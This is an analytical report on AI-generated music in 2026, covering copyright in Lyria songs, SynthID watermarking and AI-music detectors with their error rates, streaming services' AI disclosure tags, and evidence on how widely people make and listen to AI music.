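People can still own what they contribute. Someone who writes a poem and has Lyria sing it keeps the copyright in the words. The Office also accepted that people may protect a creative selection or arrangement of generated material, or substantial changes to it. A musician who generates a dozen passages, cuts them into a new order and records a guitar part over them could claim the arrangement and the guitar part, but not the generated passages. Anyone registering such a song would have to disclose the AI-generated parts and leave them out of the claim.

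Editing tools such as those in Google Flow Music may therefore let users own more of a song than the Gemini app does, depending on how they use the tools. Writing a new second verse is authorship, but asking the software to regenerate the verse is still a prompt.

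## Watermarks, detection and AI labels

Streaming services and listeners may not be able to tell by ear whether AI made a song, so they need other evidence. They can look for a watermark, an inaudible signal that a generator puts into its audio. They can use AI detection software, which infers from the sound whether a track came from a generator. Or they can rely on a disclosure tag, a statement from the label or distributor that AI made part or all of the track.

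| Method | Who must cooperate | What it can prove | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The company behind the generator, which must add the mark and let others check for it | That this company's AI made at least some of the audio | Other companies' models don't add the mark, and editing can weaken it |
| AI detection | Nobody involved in making the track | Only that the sound resembles the output of AI generators | It misses some AI tracks and flags some human ones |
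| Disclosure tag | The musician and the label or distributor | What the supplier says about the track, including facts that leave no trace in the sound | Suppliers can leave it out, by mistake or on purpose |

### Whether people can hear the difference

In November 2025 Deezer published a survey in which 97% of people couldn't tell AI-generated from human-made music. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey for Deezer with 9,000 adults in eight countries. Each person heard three tracks and had to say which were entirely AI-generated.

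The 97% apparently includes everyone who got at least one track wrong. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, so 87.5% of people would fail by guessing. The real result was worse, which suggests that these particular tracks misled people. Perhaps the human recording sounded artificial, or the AI songs were unusually convincing.

The three tracks in Deezer's survey are too few to measure how well people recognize AI music in general. A better test would use many songs and compare the share of correct answers with the 50% expected from guessing. Deezer also licenses AI detection software, so it benefits if people think they can't identify AI music by ear. Still, the survey is reasonable evidence that streaming services can't rely on listeners to identify it.

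### How SynthID marks a song

A watermark can be too quiet to hear and still be easy for software to find, because the software adds up tiny changes across the whole track. In a simple version, the generator has a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, $w_i$, and adds a very small amount of it to each number $x_i$ in the audio:

$$y_i = x_i + \alpha w_i.$$

To check a file, the software multiplies each number by the matching entry in the pattern and takes the average:

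$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i w_i.$$

$c$ is close to zero in unmarked music, because the positive and negative products roughly cancel, and close to $\alpha$ in marked music. Suppose the numbers in the music have a typical size of 1 and the mark has a strength of 0.01. Over a million numbers, $c$ varies by chance by about 0.001, a tenth of the mark's strength. Over 10,000 numbers, the chance variation is 0.01, as large as the mark. A long excerpt therefore gives a much more reliable answer than a very short one.

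Newer systems replace the fixed pattern with neural networks. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains that developers train one network to add the watermark and another to find it. They train the two together so that people can't hear the watermark but the second network can still read it after ordinary processing.

Google DeepMind outlined its watermarking method, SynthID, in 2023, when it introduced the first Lyria. SynthID converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment. It adds the watermark to the spectrogram and converts the result back into sound. Google DeepMind said it had designed the watermark to survive common changes such as MP3 compression, and that its software could detect it in just part of a track. The company hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to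 reproduce the method, and may have changed the method since 2023.

#### Checking a file in Gemini

When Google launched Lyria 3 in February, it also let people upload audio to Gemini and ask whether Google AI made it, as they already could with images and video. According to Yawili and Hamed Torres, Gemini looks for SynthID and also applies "its own reasoning" before it answers.

If the software finds the watermark, Google's AI almost certainly produced some of the audio. If it doesn't, any comments Gemini makes about robotic vocals or generic lyrics are only a language model's opinion. Users can tell these two kinds of evidence apart by checking whether the answer mentions SynthID.

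SynthID identifies content from Google's AI, and songs from Suno or Udio don't carry its mark, so a song without the mark may still be AI-generated. Suppose a collection has 50 human recordings, five songs from Gemini and 45 from other companies' generators. Even if the software finds all five Gemini songs, 45 of the 95 songs without a SynthID mark are AI-generated.

A SynthID mark also does not show that a person did little of the work. A producer might add ten seconds of Lyria-generated drums to an otherwise human recording, and the software could correctly find the mark in those ten seconds.

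#### Whether watermarks survive

Google doesn't seem to have published error rates for SynthID in music, so the best evidence comes from other watermarks. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compares three of them. After heavy MP3 or AAC compression, the detection software found the watermark in 97% to 100% of marked files and reported one in at most 1% of unmarked files. A well-designed watermark therefore usually survives ordinary compression.

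Results were much less consistent with neural codecs, a newer kind of compression in which a neural network rebuilds the sound from a compact description. With codecs that the watermarks' developers hadn't prepared for, detection ranged from 0% to 99.5%, depending on the watermark and codec. The rebuilt audio can sound similar to the original but lose the tiny changes that make up the watermark.

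*NeuMark* (2026) reports the same weakness and finds that some ordinary edits remain difficult for every watermark it compares. Its own watermark works with a speech codec, so its results may not apply to songs. Neither comparison shows how often SynthID would survive editing, but together they give reason to doubt that an edited Gemini track would always keep its watermark.

### How AI detection works

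Detectors can identify AI songs even from companies that add no watermark. A generator's decoder, which produces the final sound wave, can leave faint, regularly spaced peaks in the song's frequencies, at positions that depend on the generator's design. Detectors look for these peaks, or learn other differences between human and AI music from large numbers of tracks.

In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on music from ten generators, including Suno, Udio and Lyria RealTime. They matched the AI tracks to human recordings in style, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by learning, for example, that AI music was more often electronic. In most tests, they gave each detector only 10 seconds of a track.

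On clean files, the best detectors averaged between 99.5% and 99.8% accuracy on the human and AI tracks. Two commercial services did far worse. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of the AI music, and Resemble AI, which is better known for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8% of the human music as AI.

Liu and colleagues then tested the detectors on harder material. The table shows the share of tracks that five of the detectors got wrong. The part-human tracks were human compositions that an AI model had remixed, and the older recordings were human-made tracks that musicians had uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010.

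| Detector | AI tracks missed after MP3 compression | AI tracks missed after AAC compression | Part-human tracks missed | Older human recordings wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's published method | 12.3% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 5.6% |
| AST | 24.9% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 20.2% |
| M5 | 15.2% | 1.9% | 20.1% | 24.2% |
| ResNet18+Spec | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | More than 40% |
| Ircam Amplify | 63.6% | 26.2% | 39.6% | Not tested |

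ResNet18+Spec appears nearly perfect on familiar music, but it mislabels more than two in five unfamiliar human tracks as AI. It may have learned what the human recordings in its training set sounded like and classified anything else as AI. Deezer's published method raises far fewer false alarms because it detects specific traces left by the generator. But it missed many tracks from several generators that weren't in its training data, so it may simply be biased toward labeling music as human. That bias would be a problem each time a company releases a new model.

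Editing can affect detection much more than compression does. Changing the loudness barely affected Deezer's method, but another common type of edit made it miss 93.6% of AI tracks. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) confirm that existing detectors' performance "collapses" after simple changes to the audio. Two of them work at Deezer, and the team has designed a detector to withstand such changes. Deezer's live system may therefore already be better than the version Liu and colleagues tested.

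Editing can also make human music look AI-generated. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) notes that people compress, remix and remaster songs before posting them online. It argues that developers should test detectors on edited human recordings as well as clean ones.

#### What a flag means

How much to trust a flag depends on how common AI music is in the collection. If a fraction $p$ of tracks are AI-generated, and a detector catches a fraction $s$ of them but also flags a fraction $f$ of the human tracks, the probability that a flagged track is AI-generated is

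$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI tracks and wrongly flags 5.6% of human ones, as Deezer's method did with the older recordings. If a third of the tracks are AI-generated, roughly the share among new deliveries to Apple Music, about 89% of flags are correct. In an older catalogue where only 1% are AI-generated, about 15% of flags are correct, and the rest fall on human musicians' work.

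A false label could drive listeners away from those musicians. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* cites a peer-reviewed study from March 2026 in which people engaged less deeply with music labeled as AI-generated, even when a human had composed it. That reaction also gives people who use AI a reason not to disclose it.

### Apple's tags and the promised label

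Apple began with disclosure tags. On 4 March 2026, two weeks after Google launched Lyria 3, it told record labels and distributors that they could immediately start adding AI Transparency Tags to the music they deliver. Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* reported that Apple planned to require the tags for new content later.

There were originally four tags. "Track" means that AI generated a material portion of the recording, and "Composition" means the same for the lyrics or music. "Artwork" and "Music Video" cover the images. If a person sings lyrics written by a chatbot, the song should therefore have the Composition tag but not the Track tag. A watermark in generated audio or a detector that looks for traces of a generator could not reveal this use of AI, because the recording is of a real performance.

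Apple made the tags mandatory in an email to industry partners on 20 August. According to Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026), suppliers must use them whenever AI made "a material portion" of the content. The rule also covers "anything that is primarily derived from a generative AI service", which includes songs from services such as Suno and Gemini. Apple doesn't define "material", so a song with an AI-generated backing choir could be hard to classify.

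In the same email, Apple promised to show the tags to listeners. *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content* (Mendes, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that "Made With AI" labels would appear "later this year". Apple apparently hadn't launched them by early December.

Apple's instructions to suppliers also lag behind its announcement. Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*, noted that Apple's delivery specification still called the tags optional two days after the email. The October version (Apple, 2026) adds a fifth tag but still calls the tags "optional" and keeps the rule "If omitted, none is assumed".

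Anthony (2026), in *Apple's New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse*, had criticized this combination in March, arguing that tagging isn't really a requirement if leaving out a tag means that a song contains no AI. The two rules can coexist, because tags can be required for songs that contain AI and left off songs that don't. "Optional" may just mean that Apple's system accepts a delivery without the tag, as it must for human-made songs.

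Anthony's broader objection, that self-reporting without verification protects platforms rather than artists, is harder to answer. Apple can't distinguish a supplier who checked and found no AI from one who never asked the musician. It could fix this by requiring suppliers to state whether AI was used in each track, but some would still lie. Sony Music said in March that it had asked streaming services to remove more than 135,000 songs by fraudsters who had used AI to impersonate its artists. Such fraudsters are unlikely to tag their work.

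#### How Apple checks

In April, Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, said the company had built technology to "exactly see what music people are delivering us", including which AI model made it. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening* reported that Apple uses its internal systems to verify what suppliers disclose.

"Exactly" is a strong claim, and Apple has published no error rates to support it. Liu and colleagues didn't include Apple's detector in their tests. Belfiore (2026) noted in *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés*, a report from the French technology site Clubic, that Apple had not given a date for the new requirement or said how it would enforce it. If the detector contradicts a supplier, Apple might add the tag itself, reject the song or ask for an explanation.

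The only consequence Apple describes is for fraud, and it doesn't remove songs just because AI made them. In *Measuring Impact*, a page for labels and distributors, Apple says it automatically removes a song that came from an AI platform if most of its plays come from manipulation, such as bots. Apple also promises there that a human reviews every suspected case before it takes anything down, so the process can't be fully automatic.

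### What other services do

Deezer uses its own detector, introduced in January 2025, rather than relying on record labels to disclose AI. It now marks music that is entirely AI-generated, and has licensed the detector to Sacem, the French society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers. Deezer's approach can catch dishonest suppliers, which Apple's tags alone can't. But Apple's tags can cover partial uses of AI, while Deezer's published method did poorly on tracks that were partly human-made.

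Spotify started showing AI use in its song credits in April 2026, but only if artists disclose it through their label or distributor. Music Business Worldwide quotes Spotify's warning that a song without such a credit may still contain AI. This is more cautious than Apple's rule for missing tags.

Spotify has also announced an "AI Persona" badge, which concerns who the artist appears to be. Stereogum pointed out in August that this wasn't quite the same as labeling AI-generated music.

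Suppliers must use Apple's fifth tag, also called "Persona", for an artist whose public image is a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist, whether or not AI made the music. A real guitarist who uses such a picture as their public image would need the tag. Someone who releases Gemini songs under their own name and photograph would need the tags for the music but not the Persona tag.

YouTube Music, the service closest to Lyria, started rolling out its own AI label in October. Li (2026) reports in *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen* that the label appears in the player when a song is "created primarily using generative AI", for example when a model produced the composition and vocals. Google could check songs there for SynthID, but this would only identify songs made with its own AI.

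Services may eventually agree on common labels. In July a group of music organizations, including IFPI and RIAA, which represent record companies, proposed voluntary labels that distinguish "AI-Generated" from "AI-Assisted" recordings. To count as AI-assisted, a recording must have human lead vocals and human performances on the main instruments. These labels would give listeners more information than Apple's single label, "Made With AI", which Alston says Apple plans to use even when AI made only the cover.

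Bandcamp and Qobuz ban AI-generated songs instead of labeling them. Beatport has announced that it will ban fully generated songs and tag AI-assisted ones. Enforcing these bans still requires a way to recognize AI-generated songs.

### A Gemini track on Apple Music

Suppose someone makes a three-minute song in Gemini and downloads it. They trim the introduction, brighten the vocals and add their own guitar part. Then they send the song to Apple Music through a distributor, with the cover that Nano Banana made.

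If the person releasing the song is honest, the tags will show that AI was used, however much the audio has been edited. Gemini generated most of the recording and wrote the lyrics and tune, so the song needs the Track and Composition tags, and the cover art needs the Artwork tag. The distributor has to ask about AI use and pass on the answers.

If they say nothing, Apple assumes the song contains no AI unless its detector flags it. The detector would have a fair chance of catching this song, since trimming and brightening are mild changes and most of the audio is still Gemini's, but the new guitar part makes the result less certain. In tests by Liu and colleagues, detectors missed between 0% and about 40% of part-human tracks. Those tests included Lyria RealTime but not Lyria 3, which works differently, so even the published detectors might do better or worse on this song.

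SynthID would provide the strongest proof and would probably survive these edits, but someone has to check for it, and Apple hasn't said that it checks. The distributor could do so by uploading the file to Gemini. An Apple Music subscriber couldn't easily do the same, because songs downloaded from the service are locked to Apple's software.

An honest supplier would tag the track as AI-made, and Apple's detector might identify it if a dishonest supplier didn't. In either case, subscribers who play the song won't see a warning until Apple launches its "Made With AI" label.

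## What is known about engagement and adoption

Reports on AI music often quote Google's count of songs alongside Apple's upload and listening figures, although these measure different things. A song that someone makes in Gemini and sends to a friend adds to Google's count, but Apple and Spotify never receive it. If a thousand AI songs are uploaded to Apple Music and nobody plays them, Apple's upload figures rise but its listening figures don't.

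| Measure | Who can count it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the host app | Google for Gemini, Apple for Apple Music | What people did in the app |
| Tracks made | The company that runs the generator | Whether anyone played the track again |
| Tracks uploaded to streaming services | Services that can detect AI music, such as Apple Music and Deezer | Songs that people keep or share privately |
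| Listening | The same streaming services | Plays in Gemini, in Suno, in chats and from downloaded files |

App use is evidence about engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, and whether they return or subscribe. The other three kinds of evidence are about adoption, meaning how many people make, publish or listen to AI music, but they are counts of tracks and plays, not people.

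### Songs made in Gemini

Google's daily limits give some idea of how it expected people to use Lyria 3. Free users get ten tracks a day, which is enough for several attempts at a birthday song. Someone who wants to make music all evening will run out and has a reason to pay for a subscription, which allows 20 to 100 tracks a day. In March, the daily limits for three-minute songs were 10 on the AI Plus plan, 20 on Pro and 50 on Ultra, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app now lets you create 3-minute songs with Lyria 3 Pro*. An Ultra subscriber could therefore make two and a half hours of music a day.

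The limits also hold down Google's costs. Developers pay $0.04 for a 30-second clip, so a free user who made 10 clips every day would use $12 worth of music a month at that price, though Google's own cost is presumably lower. The share links, by contrast, encourage use, since each song a user sends, with its cover picture, shows the recipient what Gemini can do. All this is evidence of what Google hoped for, but it doesn't show how many people made or shared songs.

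Google has given at least one count of the songs made with Lyria 3. On 29 April 2026, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that Lyria 3 had generated over 150 million songs since launching in the Gemini app. That was 70 days after the launch, so the average was about 2.1 million songs a day. Pichai's wording doesn't make clear whether the total includes songs made with Lyria 3 elsewhere, such as in YouTube's Dream Track.

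Those songs could have come from many people or relatively few. If each person made one song, 150 million people tried the feature, about one in six of Gemini's monthly users at the time. If each made ten, which a free user could do in a day, 15 million people tried it, or fewer than one in fifty. The total also doesn't show whether people came back every week or lost interest after an afternoon. To show that, Google would have to publish something like the share of people who made another song a month after their first.

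Google seems to have said little about music since then. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, held in July, Pichai (2026) reported that the number of people making videos in Gemini each day had risen 40% since Omni, a new model, launched in May. Pichai also praised the app's new agents but didn't mention Lyria. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), published in August, gives usage data for voice, camera and images but not for songs. Companies choose which milestones to announce, so this isn't evidence that people stopped making music, though a fast-growing song count would have suited both occasions.

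In August, Gemini was generating more than 150 million images a day, roughly the number of songs it had generated in its first ten weeks with Lyria 3. Music was therefore a small part of what people did with Gemini's creative tools. But people have more uses for a picture than for a song, and small businesses make marketing images in the app, so music could be far less used than images and still be a success.

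### Gemini's growth

The growth of the Gemini app itself is much better documented. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, collected the figures from Alphabet's quarterly results, and Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* covered the announcements at Google's developer conference in May. Together with Google's August announcement, they give this series:

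| Date | Monthly users of the Gemini app |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 400 million |
| October 2025 | 650 million |
| Early February 2026 | More than 750 million |
| May 2026 | More than 900 million |
| July 2026 | 950 million |
| August 2026 | More than 1 billion |
| October 2026 | More than 1 billion |

Lyria 3 arrived two weeks after the February figure. Between February and May, Gemini's monthly users grew by roughly 45 million a month, compared with about 30 million a month over the preceding winter. That acceleration is weak evidence that music attracted users, because the app had gained about 50 million a month between May and October 2025, when it couldn't generate songs. Most of these figures are also round thresholds that Google announced after passing them, so small changes in the rate mean little.

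There are other explanations for the growth. Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* attributed most of Gemini's adoption to its installation on Android devices. Google also kept improving the app's main models, and in the *Q4 earnings call* in early February, Pichai credited the company's momentum to one of them, Gemini 3. Search Engine Journal noted that Google didn't explain in August how it measured its billion users or what someone must do to count as one, so the total may count a person who opens Gemini once a month to set a timer the same as a person who makes songs every day.

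Stronger evidence of engagement with the app comes from outside Google. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement company Comscore that Gemini's share of the prompts Americans typed into seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore didn't disclose how many people it tracked. If the estimates are about right, people were using Gemini much more, not just finding it on their phones. But Comscore's totals don't separate requests for songs from other prompts.

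Subscription results are also hard to attribute to Lyria 3. Pichai called the first quarter of 2026 the strongest ever for Google's consumer AI plans and attributed this mainly to the Gemini app. Lyria 3 was in the app for only the last six weeks of that quarter, and Google began offering three-minute songs to subscribers six days before the quarter ended.

#### The comparison with Nano Banana

Before Lyria 3, Google had added Nano Banana, a popular image generator, to Gemini in August 2025. Glitchwire, a small technology site, cited Engadget's live coverage of the May conference as saying that a lot of Gemini's growth had come from Nano Banana. Glitchwire attributed this to people showing generated images to their friends, who then try the tool themselves.

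The timing fits, because the increase from 400 million to 650 million users includes the months just after Nano Banana's release. The scale is also plausible, since Neowin reported more than 50 billion images by May 2026. But the attribution is a journalist's and secondhand, and the increase also includes three months before the release. Nano Banana suggests that a creative feature might bring many people to Gemini. Lyria 3 can spread the same way, through links and downloads, but there seem to be no comparable reports that it drew new users.

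*Gemini's Music Generator* compared the Gemini app's 750 million users with the much smaller user bases of Suno and Udio. Google could reach far more people, but the 750 million figure doesn't show how many of them use the music feature, because Gemini had those users before the feature was added.

A controlled comparison could show whether Lyria 3 increased use of Gemini. Lyria 3 worked in eight languages at first, so Google could check, for example, whether Gemini use grew faster among Spanish speakers than among Italian speakers, who had to prompt Lyria in another language. Google could also show the music button to some users and hide it from others. Companies often run such tests, but Google hasn't published one for Lyria.

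### Playlist Playground

Apple doesn't seem to have published any usage figures for Playlist Playground. It has little commercial reason to, because the feature comes with a subscription people already pay for.

Playlist Playground is useful to Apple if it leads subscribers to listen longer or cancel less often. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people who try new playlist tools are probably already keener listeners. Apple offers the feature only in the United States, so it could make a better comparison between changes in American subscribers' listening and changes in another country, such as Canada.

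Subscription totals provide little information about the use of AI music features. YouTube Music and Premium had their largest quarterly increase in paying subscribers since 2018 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Pichai, the same quarter in which YouTube Music introduced its own AI playlist generator for subscribers. But Premium also removes advertisements from YouTube's videos, which may matter more to most buyers than playlists.

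### Suno's users

People who open Suno generally want to make a song, so its numbers are better evidence of demand for music generation than Gemini's user total. Baldin (2026) reported in March that Suno's co-founder Mikey Shulman had said more than 100 million people had made music on the service and 2 million were paying for it. Baldin also cited a November 2025 Billboard story that Suno was producing seven million songs a day, enough to match Spotify's entire catalogue every two weeks.

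Suno's 100 million appears to include everyone who ever made a song, while Google counts people who used Gemini in a given month, so the two totals aren't comparable. *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users* (Varvaris, 2026) described a leaked dataset with more than 55 million unique email addresses. The leak may have been incomplete, and one person can have several addresses, but it is outside evidence that Suno has had tens of millions of users.

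Suno's 2 million subscribers are the best evidence of engagement with AI music, because people who pay every month presumably expect to keep using the service. If they paid an average of $10 a month, a figure chosen only for illustration, Suno would take in $240 million a year. Subscribers are only about 2% of the people who have tried Suno.

Investors expect much more growth. In June Suno raised over $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, up from $2.45 billion the previous November, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026).

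Putting a music generator into a very popular app doesn't by itself seem to make people use it. Gemini had over 750 million monthly users when it began producing about 2.1 million songs a day with Lyria, less than a third of Suno's seven million. But Suno makes two tracks for each prompt while Lyria makes one, so Gemini handled about 60% as many requests as Suno, which is respectable for a new feature limited to 30-second tracks.

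Few of these songs reach streaming services. In January 2026 Deezer was receiving over 60,000 AI tracks a day. Even if all of them had come from Suno, they would be less than 1% of the songs Suno was generating each day two months earlier. Some songs may go only to other services, but distributors usually deliver to many services at once. Most generated songs evidently stay with the person who made them, or are rejected attempts.

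### Uploads and listening on streaming services

In April, Apple Music's Oliver Schusser said that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service each month were "100% AI", AppleInsider reported. RouteNote quoted Schusser's estimate of how much people listened to them: "I'm rounding but it's below 0.5% of usage". Apple also said in an open letter to the music industry, covered by 9to5Mac, that AI music accounts for significantly less than 1% of all plays.

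Deezer publishes figures more often. AI tracks made up about 39% of its daily deliveries in January, and Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reported in July that the share had reached half. A company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day by October. AI tracks exceed half of deliveries "on peak days", according to the announcement, so the usual share may be somewhat lower than Paste's headline suggests. AI tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams.

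Deezer's figures suggest that AI tracks are adding to a fairly steady supply of other music, not replacing it. If 60,000 AI tracks a day were 39% of deliveries in January, Deezer was also receiving about 94,000 other tracks a day. If 90,000 a day were half of deliveries in October, it was receiving about 90,000 others. These estimates are rough because the published numbers are rounded.

Upload counts are a poor measure of how many people have adopted AI music, because one person with a generator and a distribution account can release hundreds of tracks. Neither Apple nor Deezer appears to have said how many accounts the 90,000 tracks a day come from.

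#### Different denominators

Apple's upload share, a third, is a fraction of the tracks that arrived in one month, while its listening share, 0.5%, is a fraction of all plays across the catalogue. The figures therefore don't show that a third of new music gets 0.5% of the attention. New songs by humans also have to compete with decades of existing music.

Suppose that new releases attract 5% of all plays, and that all plays of AI music go to new releases. AI tracks' share of the plays of new releases would then be

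$$\frac{0.5\%}{5\%} = 10\%.$$

In this example, AI tracks make up a third of new tracks but get a tenth of the plays that go to new tracks, so the average new human track gets 4.5 times as many plays as the average new AI track. Comparing AI's share of uploads directly with its share of all plays would have put the ratio at about 100.

The 5% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If new releases drew 20% of plays, AI tracks would get only 2.5% of those, and the average human release would have nearly 20 times as many plays. Schusser also said "below" 0.5%, so the AI share could be smaller. AI tracks do worse than human ones under both assumptions, but calculating how much worse requires knowing what share of plays new releases get. The averages also don't show that a few hits take a large part of the listening and that most new songs by humans get few plays too.

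#### Fraud and recommendations

Deezer's listening share is at least twice as high as Apple's, and fraud may account for much of the difference. Wendel reports that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, for instance because bots played the tracks to collect royalties. If that proportion still held, genuine listening would be 15% of the current 1% to 3%, or 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams, which is close to Apple's figure. But 85% was the maximum, and Apple hasn't said whether it removes manipulated plays before it calculates its share.

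Low listening doesn't necessarily mean that people reject AI songs when they hear them, because any new song will struggle if no service recommends it. *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that Deezer keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, playlists and charts. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that Spotify has said it will stop recommending the AI artists it labels. Listening shares on such services therefore reflect their policies as well as their users' tastes.

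#### AI tracks in people's libraries

A small share of plays can still reach many listeners. In November, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had no such tracks.

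The 57% figure is compatible with Apple's listening share, because someone who has one AI track among 1,000 songs and plays them all equally often gives AI music 0.1% of their plays. The figure is also the most striking evidence that AI music has reached ordinary listeners, most of whom apparently didn't notice.

There are two reasons for caution. People who switch to Deezer may differ from other listeners, and Deezer's detector has to check every song in a library, so even rare mistakes add up. If a detector wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of human songs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a library of $n$ human songs is

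$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

In a library of 500 songs, the chance that at least one is wrongly flagged as AI is 39% if the error rate is one in 1,000, and 5% if it is one in 10,000. The 57% figure is therefore persuasive only if Deezer's error rate on people's existing libraries is extremely low. Counting people who have at least five AI tracks, or who have played one recently, would be more reliable.

#### What neither share includes

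When a user sends a Gemini track to a friend, streaming services record neither an upload nor a play. If each of Lyria 3's first 150 million songs had been played once by its maker and once by a friend, Apple and Deezer would have seen none of those 300 million plays. Their data also leaves out songs that people play inside Suno. Apple's 0.5% estimate covers only the AI music people hear on Apple Music, so the total amount they hear could be much higher.

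### How investors and competitors reacted

Spotify's shares briefly lost that day's gains after Google's launch. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research division, wrote in a note quoted by The Star that they didn't expect the launch to be "a deal-breaker for Spotify", but that it could force the company to release an AI mixing feature soon.

The prediction about mixing held up fairly well. In May, Spotify announced a deal with Universal that would let subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by some of the label's artists. Unlike in Gemini, users would start from a recording they already know. Reuters presented the deal as a way for Spotify to compete with Suno and Udio, so the deal isn't good evidence that Google forced Spotify to act.

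OpenAI could be a more direct competitor to Google. In February, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI was building a music generator for ChatGPT, which, like Gemini, already has a large audience.

When Suno launched v6 with its label partners in September, it said it would retire its previous models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). Deezer promised a switch, due in December, that removes fully AI-generated songs from search results. The switch doesn't cover songs that musicians made with some help from AI, which Deezer finds harder to detect.

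### Habit, novelty, flood or threat

The argument that making songs has become a mainstream habit rests on private use. Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, one of Suno's investors, told Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter*, that the company's real business is people making music for themselves and that it doesn't depend on hits. Martin has a financial interest in this claim, but Suno's figures are consistent with it: users were making seven million songs a day and 2 million people paid, though hardly any of the songs went to streaming services. On this view, low listening shares on Apple Music aren't a sign of failure, because people make the songs for themselves. But there is no evidence that the other 98% of Suno's users, or most people who tried Lyria 3, kept making songs.

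Those missing people are the best argument for calling Lyria 3 a novelty. Google promoted it as a fun way for people to express themselves, and a joke song is less funny after the first listen. In Deezer's November survey, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down five points from a year earlier. Enthusiasm fell particularly fast among Americans. The share who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37%, and the share who expect it to play a significant role in making music fell by 11 points to 51%.

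But opinions about AI music and use of it can move in opposite directions. Across all eight countries, the share of people who said they had never listened to fully AI-generated music fell by seven points to 32%. In Brazil, 63% thought they had heard some, up from 46%. If the novelty account is right, the number of songs made each day should also peak and then fall. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because Google and Suno have published only occasional totals.

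Barmack argues that AI music will produce a flood of unheard tracks, comparing it to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which could make almost unlimited astonishing videos that not many people turned out to want. Barmack adds that fans fall in love with artists as well as songs, and a generator doesn't supply an artist. For music on streaming services, this is the best supported of the four accounts. Apple and Deezer measured uploads and listening separately, with their own detectors, and both found that a great deal of AI music is uploaded but little is played. The gap is smaller than it looks from the raw percentages, for the reasons above, but only very generous assumptions would close it. Barmack's argument applies less well to a song someone made for their mother, because she is attached to the person who sent it.

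A flood of AI tracks could do harm even if few people listen to them. If AI tracks collected 0.5% of a $1 million royalty pool, $5,000 would go to their uploaders instead of other rights holders. That is a small loss for the industry as a whole, and Deezer withholds royalties for streams it identifies as fraudulent. The larger fear is about future losses. Wendel's October announcement cites a study by CISAC, an international confederation of royalty-collecting societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, which forecast that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. CISAC represents the people who would lose that money, and Deezer took part in the study. For streaming services to match the forecast, listening to AI music would have to increase many times over in two years.

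Working musicians could lose income from other work much sooner than from streaming. Businesses that use Lyria for soundtracks might otherwise have paid a composer or a stock music library, and any lost fees wouldn't appear in Apple's or Deezer's figures. In the November survey, 69% of people agreed that fully AI-generated music threatens the livelihoods of current and future artists. Measuring actual losses would take data on commissions, licensing fees and session work, which streaming services don't collect.
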